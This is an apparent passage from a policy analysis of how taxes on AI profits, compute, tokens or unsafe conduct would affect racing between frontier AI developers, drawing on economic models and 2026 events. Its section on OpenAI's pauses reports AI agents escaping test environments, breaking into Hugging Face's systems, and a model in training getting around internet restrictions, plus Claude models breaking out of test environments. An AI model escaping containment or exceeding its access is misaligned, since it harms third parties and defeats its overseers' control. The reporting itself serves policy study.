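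The same tax can therefore affect two developers differently. Suppose a large company and a startup each have future profits worth 130, and each can gain 15 by skipping some tests, with a 10% chance of a disaster that ends the business. The startup's profits all come from AI, but 100 of the large company's 130 comes from search advertising. With no tax, both hurry, because 15 is more than the expected loss of 13. A 30% tax on AI profit alone has these effects:

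| Developer | Gain from hurrying | Expected loss in a disaster | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 10.5 | 9.1 | Hurry |
| Large company that wants more AI profit | 10.5 | 12.1 | Wait |
| Large company that wants to protect its search advertising | 15 | 12.1 | Hurry |

The large company in the second row has a valuable business that the tax doesn't apply to, so the tax makes it more careful. In the third row, the company hurries to keep advertising income it would otherwise lose to a rival, and the tax doesn't apply to that income either. Alphabet probably has both motives, so the tax's effect on its safety is hard to predict. The disaster also has to be bad enough to threaten the search business. If regulators would shut down only the company's AI products after an accident, it would have much less to lose.

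This makes a tax on AI profit look somewhat better for improving safety than for slowing development. The tax favors large companies over startups, but at least some large companies have something to lose, which gives them a reason to be careful.

A startup close to running out of money is more like the banks that worried Keeley. If it will fail without a successful release, it has little more to lose from an accident. A tax on profits it may never earn gives it little reason to test the model for another month, and it may not be able to pay its staff for that long.

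## What developers did when profits, taxes and risks changed

No country has taxed frontier AI profits heavily enough to show whether developers would slow down or take more care. But developers have faced a limit on investors' returns, two changes in the tax treatment of research, a sharp fall in AI shares, and several accidents with their own models. None of these was a profit tax, and each coincided with other changes.

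### A racer with a limited prize

The closest case is OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which started at 100 times their stake. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would negotiate the cap separately with each investor and that it expected later investors to accept lower caps.

Later investors apparently accepted a lower profit cap. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

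A cap that low is severe. In an earlier example, an investor who could turn 100 into 10,000 needed only a 1.5% chance of success. Capping the return at 900 removes 92% of the gain and raises the chance needed to about 17%.

OpenAI still moved fast while its cap on investors' returns was in force, releasing GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT probably did more than any other product to start the present race. Microsoft invested a few months after the cap began. It wasn't part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so it may have accepted a limit other than 100 times its investment. In April 2025, with the cap still in place, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a clause saying the company might adjust its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective than the rival (*OpenAI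 says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

OpenAI's profit cap was a poor imitation of a tax, so what happened under it is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a smaller prize calms a race. The cap limited what investors and employees could take out of OpenAI, not what OpenAI could earn, and the excess went to OpenAI's own nonprofit. Someone running the company for its mission may have preferred that to paying investors. DeepMind would have received nothing if OpenAI won, so the cap did little to narrow the gap between the winning and losing organizations.

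The cap on investors' returns also replaced a stricter limit. Before 2019, OpenAI was only a nonprofit, and nobody could invest in it for profit. The most an investor could earn rose from zero to 100 times the stake, and OpenAI sped up, as supporters of the tax would predict. But OpenAI wanted to go faster before it looked for a way to pay for it. It wrote in the announcement that it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" because the best AI systems needed so much computing power.

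The way the cap ended is more helpful to supporters. For a while, OpenAI could find investors who cared about things other than a return. Fortune (2024) suggested that some of the technology companies then considering an investment probably wanted access to OpenAI's models more than a return. As the sums grew, OpenAI needed people who mainly wanted a return. Investors in its 2024 and 2025 rounds made part of their funding conditional on a new structure, and SoftBank could have halved a $40 billion round if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

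The first investors were also getting close to the cap on their returns. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, another forum post, calculates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would already have brought them to 100 times their stake. That calculation leaves out dilution, and an investor whose share had halved as OpenAI issued new shares would have been at only 50 times. The post also cites a 2023 report in *The Economist* that a rule change would let the cap rise.

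Altman gave employees a different reason for dropping the cap in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked like one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. OpenAI switched to ordinary shares that October.

OpenAI's profit cap had little effect while the company needed a few billion dollars, but became an obstacle when it needed tens of billions. That supports the argument that a founder who doesn't care about money can still run short of it. But OpenAI could remove its own cap once it got in the way, whereas a company can only lobby against a tax.

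Twelve former OpenAI employees told the court in Musk's case that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. OpenAI then changed the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, so the final restructuring differed somewhat from the one they feared. Since then, OpenAI has raced at least as hard as before, but it has also paused training twice for safety reasons. The models became much more capable in the same months, and nobody can separate the effect of that progress from the effect of removing the profit cap.

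### Five years to deduct research

The research write-off gives much better evidence about taxes, though mostly from companies that don't build frontier AI. The rule requiring companies to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years took effect in 2022.

Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, measured the effect by comparing companies whose financial years ended in different months. The new rule already applied to companies whose year ended in December 2022, but not yet to those whose year had ended in September, October or November. Cowx and colleagues matched the two groups on observable characteristics and checked that both had followed similar trends beforehand.

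The December companies' cash tax rate rose by 9.6 percentage points, from an average of about 20%. Their research spending fell by about 4.5% relative to that of the other companies. The most research-intensive companies cut theirs by 11.6%, or a combined $18 billion in the first year.

That average is close to what the contest model in earlier sections predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a company spends $304 million on research. The deductions save it $63.8 million in tax under the old rule and $53.0 million under the new one, in present value. The saving per dollar of research therefore drops from 21 cents to 17.4 cents, and the formula (1 − t)/(1 − d) predicts that spending falls by 4.3%. Some of the agreement must be luck, since most of these companies weren't in anything like a race.

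Other research finds that companies respond much more strongly. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (2021) uses almost the same fraction to compare industries that a tax change affects differently. It estimates that the 2017 tax law cut the effective tax rate on new investment by about 2.8% and raised investment by about 17%. If AI developers responded as strongly, just slowing their tax deductions could affect their investment a good deal.

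Companies that were short of cash reduced their research, while the others largely maintained it and cut share buybacks and capital investment instead. Alphabet and Meta clearly belong to the second group, which fits the view that rich firms would not slow down. But for an AI developer, capital investment means data centers, so a company that kept its researchers and built fewer data centers might still slow down.

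There is no sign of such a cut in research spending at the frontier. Alphabet's annual reports show research spending of $31.6 billion in 2021, $39.5 billion in 2022 and $45.4 billion in 2023. Meta's rose from $24.7 billion to $35.3 billion to $38.5 billion over the same years. Increases this large could mask a cut of 4% or even 12%. Growth slowed in 2023, but both companies were laying people off that year after hiring too many, and much of Meta's research was on virtual reality.

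The five-year rule could affect startups in two opposite ways. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) find from confidential tax returns that companies making losses typically can't use all their research deductions right away, so a delay costs them less. But a startup with some revenue could owe tax even in a year when it loses money. Suppose it takes in 100 and spends 120 on domestic research, its only cost, for a loss of 20. In the first year it may deduct only a tenth of the research spending, or 12, so it has a taxable profit of 88 and owes about 18 at the 21% rate, unless it has earlier losses to use. For a young AI company with fast-growing sales, the rule could be harsher than an ordinary profit tax at the same rate.

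Many companies hadn't prepared for the rule because they expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect. Cowx and colleagues quote a manager at one firm as saying, "We really didn't plan for it." An AI profit tax could have the same problem. If developers think the next Congress will repeal it, they will carry on as before, and a study of its first year will find very little effect.

The four biggest spenders increased their capital spending by about 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, even though for most of that time the five-year rule applied and the write-off for equipment was shrinking. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, and the companies' plans for 2026 imply an increase of 75% to 80%.

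The tax change may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain much. Meta saved less by writing off research in 2025 than a tenth of what it plans to spend on capital projects in 2026, and some of the saving was for research done in earlier years. Over the same period, AI agents became good enough for companies to pay a lot for them, and that alone could explain the whole increase.

### The autumn sell-off

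AI shares fell in autumn 2026, which lowered investors' expected earnings even though tax law had not changed. The fall began when the big companies' October spending plans made Wall Street doubt that the boom could last, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. On October 30, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the planned 2026 spending of the four biggest spenders and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at up to $828 billion.

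The worst day was November 5, two days after the midterm elections. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the Nasdaq ended about 12% below its October record. Investors had watched voters reject data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that companies making chips and networking gear for data centers lost the most.

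If a share is worth the after-tax profits that investors expect, a permanent new 12% tax on all profits would also lower share prices by about 12%. Shareholders therefore lost about as much as such a tax would have cost them. A developer that responds to expected profits should have started cutting back.

No developer seems to have cut spending by early December. Christopher Wood of Jefferies expects the spending boom to end badly, so he has every reason to look for cuts. Yet on November 20 he said investors were selling "in spite of a lack of any compelling evidence as yet" that the boom had peaked, according to Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

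New money was still available too. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, during the slide, in a record-breaking offering. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in spending commitments, with around half due within five years, or about $90 billion a year. The shares dropped more than 6% before trading opened the next morning. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that by November 25, however, Anthropic was rising while infrastructure companies kept falling.

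The sell-off did not visibly delay new products either. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the release of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, on the day of the worst fall. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, at the end of the month, that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become.

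Supporters of the tax can fairly object that a month is too short. OpenAI must have planned its November release long before the election. The big companies set out their spending plans in October, before the worst of the fall, and won't report to shareholders again until about the end of January. Much of their future spending was already under contract.

The fall is also a poor proxy for the effect of a tax because of what caused it. If voters block new data centers, the companies that build and equip them lose sales, but the reward for having the best model doesn't necessarily shrink. It might even grow for a developer that already has its computing power, because fewer rivals could get more. Anthropic's rise on a day when infrastructure shares fell fits this explanation, though one day of trading is very weak evidence.

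Wood says investors fear that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, will stop financing smaller cloud companies that depend on borrowed money to buy its chips. He thinks that if that happened, the most speculative demand for computing would disappear and computing would get cheaper for everyone else. A tax that drove out weak developers could have the same effect, letting the survivors buy more computing power with the money they had left after the tax.

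### When OpenAI stopped on its own

Accidents have had a clearer effect than money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The company slowed down three times over the following weeks:

| Slowdown | Length | What stopped | What continued |
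|---|---|---|---|
| Pause announced in August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Pause announced in September | Up to 11 days | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled | A release planned for October | Existing GPT-6 models |

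OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for succeeding.

The first pause hardly affected customers. OpenAI announced it on August 18, and on September 1 published *Path to Astra*, its case for releasing GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. The model came out that week. Two more, Sol and Luna, followed later in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as releasing models at breakneck speed.

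The second pause began after a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then halted other work on its most capable models, a decision it made public on September 25. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, ending on October 1. The wider pause may have been shorter, since OpenAI first stopped only the one run.

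GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting of the three cases because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. People had expected a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in "AI #195" (November 2026). The decision seems to have delayed OpenAI by about a month.

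The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some of the work continued during them. In Gan's model, a 30% tax on the prize alone caused a delay of about four months over a takeoff lasting a year and a half. Such a tax could in principle slow AI more than these pauses did. But unlike the pauses, which were observed, the four-month delay is a calculation that assumes developers respond to the prize.

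The lasting changes may matter more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If it monitored all its work, the same computers would do about 17% less of that work. When computing power doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's model, that sets a developer back by about a month and a half. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also said that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

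The pauses also had commercial reasons, so they don't show that developers respond to danger and not to money. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Another such attack could have brought lawsuits or driven away customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

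A company protecting its future profits would have paused too. If that was part of OpenAI's motive, a tax on those profits would have made the pause slightly less attractive, as in the example of the developer deciding whether to skip some tests. The government wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop. Trump said that week that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*).

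OpenAI also stopped without waiting for its rivals. In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, but it later slowed some work after Claude models broke out of their test environments. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused training it considered non-essential.

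A developer can stop alone for a couple of weeks, despite talk of competitive pressure. No developer has tried a six-month pause on its own. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and a longer pause while a rival was catching up would show much more about how strong the pressure is.

### What a convincing test would need

The best test would follow the design Cowx and colleagues used, in which similar companies faced different taxes for a reason unrelated to their plans. American law already contains another such difference. Since 2025, companies can deduct domestic research costs immediately but must still spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years, according to the Tax Foundation. Google DeepMind has large teams in both London and California, so a researcher with access to its records could check whether the California teams grew faster after the change. But that would measure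 where Google does its research, and Google could move people without developing AI any faster or slower.

Texas may soon provide something similar. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa plans to let data centers that already have permits finish construction, but to tax those that get permits later and open in 2028 or 2029, according to 智通财经's *中期选举撕开AI交易“深渊”，万亿美元资本开支叙事面临清算时刻* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Economists could compare projects that got permits just before the cutoff with those that sought them just after. They would have to track whether canceled projects moved to other states, such as Oklahoma, where they would still be used to train models.

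Rivalry creates a harder problem. Cowx and colleagues could treat one group of companies as unaffected by what happened to the other, but AI developers watch each other constantly. In the contest between three equal firms, suppose only one firm pays the 30% tax, with no deduction:

| | Taxed firm spends | Each untaxed firm spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | – | 200 | 600 |
| Tax on one firm | 88 | 219 | 525 |
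| Tax on all three | 140 | – | 420 |

The taxed firm cuts its spending deeply because it has little chance against two stronger rivals, and the rivals spend more because it has weakened. It ends up spending 60% less than they do. Taxing all three firms would cut spending by only 30%, and taxing one cuts the total by an eighth, but an economist who compared the taxed firm with its rivals would conclude that the tax cuts spending by 60%. The study therefore has to measure the whole group as well as each firm, and separate a firm's response to the tax from its response to its rivals.

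A new national tax with a profit threshold, announced with little warning, would help economists measure how developers respond. Some developers would expect to pay it soon and others much later, and economists could compare what each did in the months after the vote with what it had planned the month before. There are only about ten frontier developers in the world, so one yearly figure for each wouldn't be enough to distinguish the tax's effect from chance. The study would need monthly records, and it would need them for several years because developers have already contracted for so many chips and buildings.

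Capital spending alone can't show whether a tax slowed racing either, because it also includes spending to serve customers. The most useful record would be how each developer divides its computing power among training new models, running existing ones and safety work. The next most useful would be planned and actual release dates, along with the safety tests that the developer scheduled, shortened or dropped. To find out whether the tax worked through investors or founders, economists would also need the terms on which developers raised money before and after it took effect.

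Companies keep most of this information secret, but much of it must already exist. OpenAI introduced a system in November for tracking and stopping its AI workloads, and Amodei has promised outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic's employees have. If Congress ever passes an AI profit tax, it could require the largest developers to give these records to a statistical agency, starting a year before the tax begins.

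## The case for taxing computing power or unsafe conduct instead

A developer pays a profit tax after it has succeeded, when any rushed training and skipped tests are already in the past. Some people would rather tax the rushing itself. A factory that pays for every ton of smoke it emits has a reason to emit less this year, whether or not it makes a profit. Faivre and Cen list this kind of pricing as one of three main reasons to tax AI, along with spreading its costs and gains more fairly and paying for oversight.

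Governments can't measure the danger of AI directly, but they can measure computing power. A compute tax charges a company for the chips, computing time or model output it uses, whatever its profit. A safety-conditional levy rises or falls with how carefully a developer behaves. A rule common to all developers limits how fast they may go, without setting a price.

### A price on speed

In the contest between three equal firms for a prize of 900, a profit tax had little effect on firms that wanted power, because it took only the part of the prize that came as money. A compute tax raises the cost of competing instead. Suppose the firms spend everything on computing, and the government adds 43% to its price. Money that used to buy 100 units now buys 70, so the firms end up with 30% less computing whatever they hope to win:

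| What the prize consists of | Computing bought under a 30% profit tax, no deductions | Computing bought under a 43% compute tax |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | 420 | 420 |
| Equal amounts of money and power | 510 | 420 |
| Nine times as much power as money | 582 | 420 |

A founder who races for power still has to buy chips. Under the compute tax, the firms spend 600 in every row, as they did with no tax, but 180 of that goes to the government.

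The delay from a tax on computing wouldn't keep growing unless the rate kept rising, though. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, points out that computing gets cheaper so quickly that even a well-enforced tax on using AI would delay developers only briefly. The same is true of a tax on training. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every year, a 43% tax would set developers back by about six months. Gordon and Patel add that a tax on training raises less revenue as companies learn to train models with less computing. The blog post proposes a tax that rises faster than the size of the training run, so that a developer might owe thirty times as much for a run ten times as large.

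A government that wanted its developers to win could also cancel a compute tax by subsidizing the same chips.

### Four charges on one developer

Imagine a profitable developer with AI sales of 200 a year. It could release its next model two months early, which would bring in another 12. It can gain the two months either by buying 10 more of computing for training or by skipping safety tests that cost 2. The table compares four charges:

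- a windfall tax of 50% on profit above a threshold the developer has already passed
- a 30% tax on training compute
- a 3% tax on the tokens it sells
- a safety levy of 2% of sales if it passes an outside audit and 10% if it fails

| Charge | Gain from buying more computing | Gain from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 |
| Windfall tax | 1 | 7 |
| Tax on training compute | −1 | 14 |
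| Tax on tokens sold | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Safety levy | 1.8 | −3.2 |

Only the tax on training compute stops the developer from buying more compute to finish sooner. A developer that faces that tax alone might save the two months by skipping tests instead, which only the safety levy stops. The windfall tax stops neither, because the developer keeps half of the gain from each.

The charges also differ in how easily a government could collect them:

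| Charge | What it makes more expensive | How the developer could avoid it | What the government must measure | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax | Nothing in particular, since costs are deductible | Book profits abroad or in another business | Profit from AI | Not until they earn money |
| Tax on training compute | Larger or more frequent training runs | Train abroad, or call the training something else | Which chips ran, and what for | Yes |
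| Tax on tokens sold | Each use by a customer | Keep its best models for its own staff, or bundle AI with other products | Tokens or AI sales | Usually not |
| Safety levy | Skipping precautions | Train models to pass the audit, or find a lenient auditor | Safety conduct | Yes, if audits begin before release |

A tax on sales wouldn't apply to unreleased models, which have caused some of the worst trouble so far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and the company's September pause began with a model still in training.

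To tax training compute, officials would need to know what each chip was doing, and the same chips can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses harder to tell apart, because the model generates tokens in both. Taxing chips when a company buys them would be simpler, and one blog post notes that it would also create a record of who has them. But it would tax a hospital's chips at the same rate as a frontier developer's.

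A flat rate would also undercharge the leading developer. One reader of *Data Taxation*, a forum post that proposes slowing AGI with a tax on data, objects to the comparison with carbon. The reader argues that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to train a more powerful kind of model creates much more danger than the companies that copy it later. A rate that rises with the size of the training run would charge the leader more, but it would also shrink the leader's lead, and in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions.

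### When expensive computing makes AI safer

Developers also use computing power for safety work, so taxing it could make them less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out when it would. In the paper's model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. More performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race but can also make its system harder to keep safe.

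The result depends on three numbers. The first, α, measures how quickly safety improves as a developer devotes more computing to it, and the second, β, measures the same for performance. The third, θ, measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. When θ is 1, for example, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer does more safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that if the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

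Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer starts with an 80% chance of causing no disaster. If a tax leads it to halve its computing, the model's formulas give these chances:

| How much harder safety gets (θ) | It halves all its computing | It halves only its computing for performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 85% | 89% |

In the top row, taxing all computing backfires because the developer loses more from cutting its safety work than it gains from having a weaker system. Exempting safety work from the tax avoids this in every row. But developers would then have a reason to call more of their work safety research, and the label would often be arguable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

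Nobody knows θ for frontier AI. People who expect AI to become much harder to control as it improves are assuming a high θ, in which case the model supports a compute tax. People who expect safety techniques to keep up easily have reason to worry that the tax would take resources away from safety work.

Jensen and colleagues also look at giving one developer cheap computing, as cloud companies already do for their partners. In their model, a very large subsidy always makes disaster less likely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, either by making the race closer or by pushing the unsubsidized developer to cut corners to keep up.

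Giving the subsidy to the more careful developer doesn't reliably solve this. It helps if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the favored developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy often makes things worse. In this model, a government that wanted to back the safest American developer would do better to give it either a large subsidy or none. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer at many settings of the model but didn't prove them. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race.

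### Paying for care and charging for haste

American politicians who think the country must beat China are unlikely to vote for a tax on training. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose tax incentives that those politicians might accept. They estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety, and they want to make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable. Developers would get a tax credit for safety research, and customers would get incentives to buy secure products. The government would also take back tax benefits from developers that turned out to be unsafe and spend the money on public safety programs.

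Taking back the benefits, which tax lawyers call recapture, adds a penalty to the plan's reward. The size of the penalty depends on which benefits the government can reclaim. Suppose the imaginary developer spends 10 a year on safety research and gets a 30% credit. If it skips its tests, it gains 14 and loses a credit of 3, so it still skips them. But if the government could also reclaim ordinary write-offs, which save the largest developers billions of dollars a year, those developers would have far more to lose.

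The plan isn't meant to slow anyone down, and in Gan's model of the AI takeoff, more safety work leads developers to go faster. When each of three labs puts 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe at any given speed falls, so the labs have less reason to hold back. They raise capabilities research from 50% of their computing to 75%, all that remains. The overall chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, so a safety credit could be worth having even if it made the race slightly faster.

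Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare rewards with penalties directly. Pairs of developers race over many rounds, and unsafe ones move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays best. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

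| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | What would be best for everyone | What developers end up doing without incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe, fast development | Unsafe, fast development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe, fast development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only the middle row needs a policy. In that row, penalties usually reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, and they can work even when punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the rival. But a highly effective penalty, unlike a reward, also discourages fast development in the top row, where the gain in speed is worth the risk. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

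These penalties and rewards directly change a developer's speed, not its finances. A safe developer might slow an unsafe one by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and might help another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. A government could imitate the penalty by suspending a careless developer's training runs for a month. A fine would imitate it less well if the developer could easily pay.

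### The token tax in Congress

The most detailed compute tax before Congress is Rep. Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which he introduced on August 6 with two other House Democrats. It would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in fields such as housing and child care. According to PRIA's summary, each company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process, or 3% of its income from AI services and of certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses.

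Casar explained the double calculation in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. He said the bill taxes companies' sales as well as tokens because companies could change what they call a token. Asked why he didn't simply raise taxes on corporate profits, as many economists would prefer, he said that profits might have nothing to do with AI, while AI sales would grow as AI put people out of work.

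The tax rates would also rise with unemployment. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents this as a way to expand the jobs program when people need it. But unemployment is the wrong trigger for slowing a race, because developers could be taking terrible risks with a new model while unemployment was low and the tax was at its lowest rate.

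That lowest rate is too small to slow anyone much. If a 3% tax on revenue lowered the prize in the three-firm contest by 3%, total spending would fall from 600 to 582. Developers would probably pass some of the tax on to customers, so spending would fall by even less. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, is willing to pay 10%. Dario Amodei has also proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, which calls most such proposals "high-level and undetailed".

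A bigger problem than the rate is that a tax on each use of a model doesn't directly tax training. Training costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs very little, and the danger that worries people about racing comes largely from training. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* makes this argument against a proposal to tax each request that software sends to a language model. The post also warns that a fixed charge per request would discourage people from combining several small models and push them toward the most powerful one available, to get more from each taxed request. Casar's tax is a percentage of value, so it shouldn't have that effect. But a developer could still train a much larger model and pay no tax until people used it.

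It isn't entirely clear how much of a developer's own use the token tax would cover. Casar's office describes a tax on tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's summary refers to tokens processed. The difference could be large, because developers now use their own models heavily for research. Taxing that use would make AI-driven research a little more expensive, which is closer to what people who fear a race would want.

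Critics of compute taxes mostly agree that the taxes would slow AI in some areas. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that it would slow automation but doesn't think that makes it sensible. The economist Pascual Restrepo, cited by PYMNTS, thinks the tax is too blunt because it would also raise the cost of AI for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The Reason Foundation makes a similar objection, arguing that "Computing is not a vice."

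ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* makes the objection that matters most for racing. ITIF, a technology policy group in Washington, argues that an American tax wouldn't slow AI worldwide and would only move investment elsewhere. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are already looking to build. (It also doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base, which are objections to Casar's reasons for the tax.)

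Some development would surely move abroad, but probably less than ITIF suggests. In Thomson Reuters' survey of proposals, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that blocking American data centers would send them overseas, but he also predicts that companies will build them in America without any of the subsidies they now get. Losing a subsidy costs a company as much as paying a tax of the same size, so a tax no larger than today's subsidies shouldn't drive many companies away, though a tax high enough to slow the race noticeably might.

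A token tax is harder to escape by moving, since the customers stay where they are. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, favors charging at the point of sale partly because this captures value where people use AI. But a token tax mostly misses training, which is the dangerous activity. A tax on training applies to that activity directly, though it can drive it abroad.

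Electricity is easier to measure than computing power or unsafe conduct, because utilities already meter it. Rep. Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centers, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Meter readings also don't show whether the electricity was used to train a model or answer a search query. Faivre and Cen point out that companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes.

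### A limit that binds everyone

A common rule limits speed directly instead of hoping that a price will do it. In Gan's model, the best common rule stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. The table sets this beside other policies in the same model:

| Policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
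| One lab slows to the pace of the best common rule | 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| Every lab puts 25% of its computing into safety | 16 months | 54% |
| Two-thirds tax on the winner's extra profit only | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that delays AI by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Tax that takes the whole prize for winning | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 16 and 20 months aren't in Gan's paper but follow from its equation for arrival dates.

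The two-thirds tax does almost as well as a one-year delay, but only at the ideal threshold and only if developers race for money. A limit also applies to developers that race for power.

Under the best common rule, labs would put only 0.06% of their computing into capabilities research, compared with 50% in the race. They would still finish because their computing power keeps doubling, reaching nearly 3,000 times its starting level by the end. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the best rule is looser, at 0.72%, and reduces the chance to about 4%.

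Gan chooses the rule that gives the labs the highest combined payoff. So even three companies that cared only about their own future profits would accept a takeoff of almost six years if each could be sure the others would keep to it. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI, what everyone besides the developers would lose in a catastrophe, and competition from foreign rivals. A Chinese developer that ignored the rule could overtake all three American labs long before the 69 months were up.

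On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not address the speed of development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

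The Accord has no penalties and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

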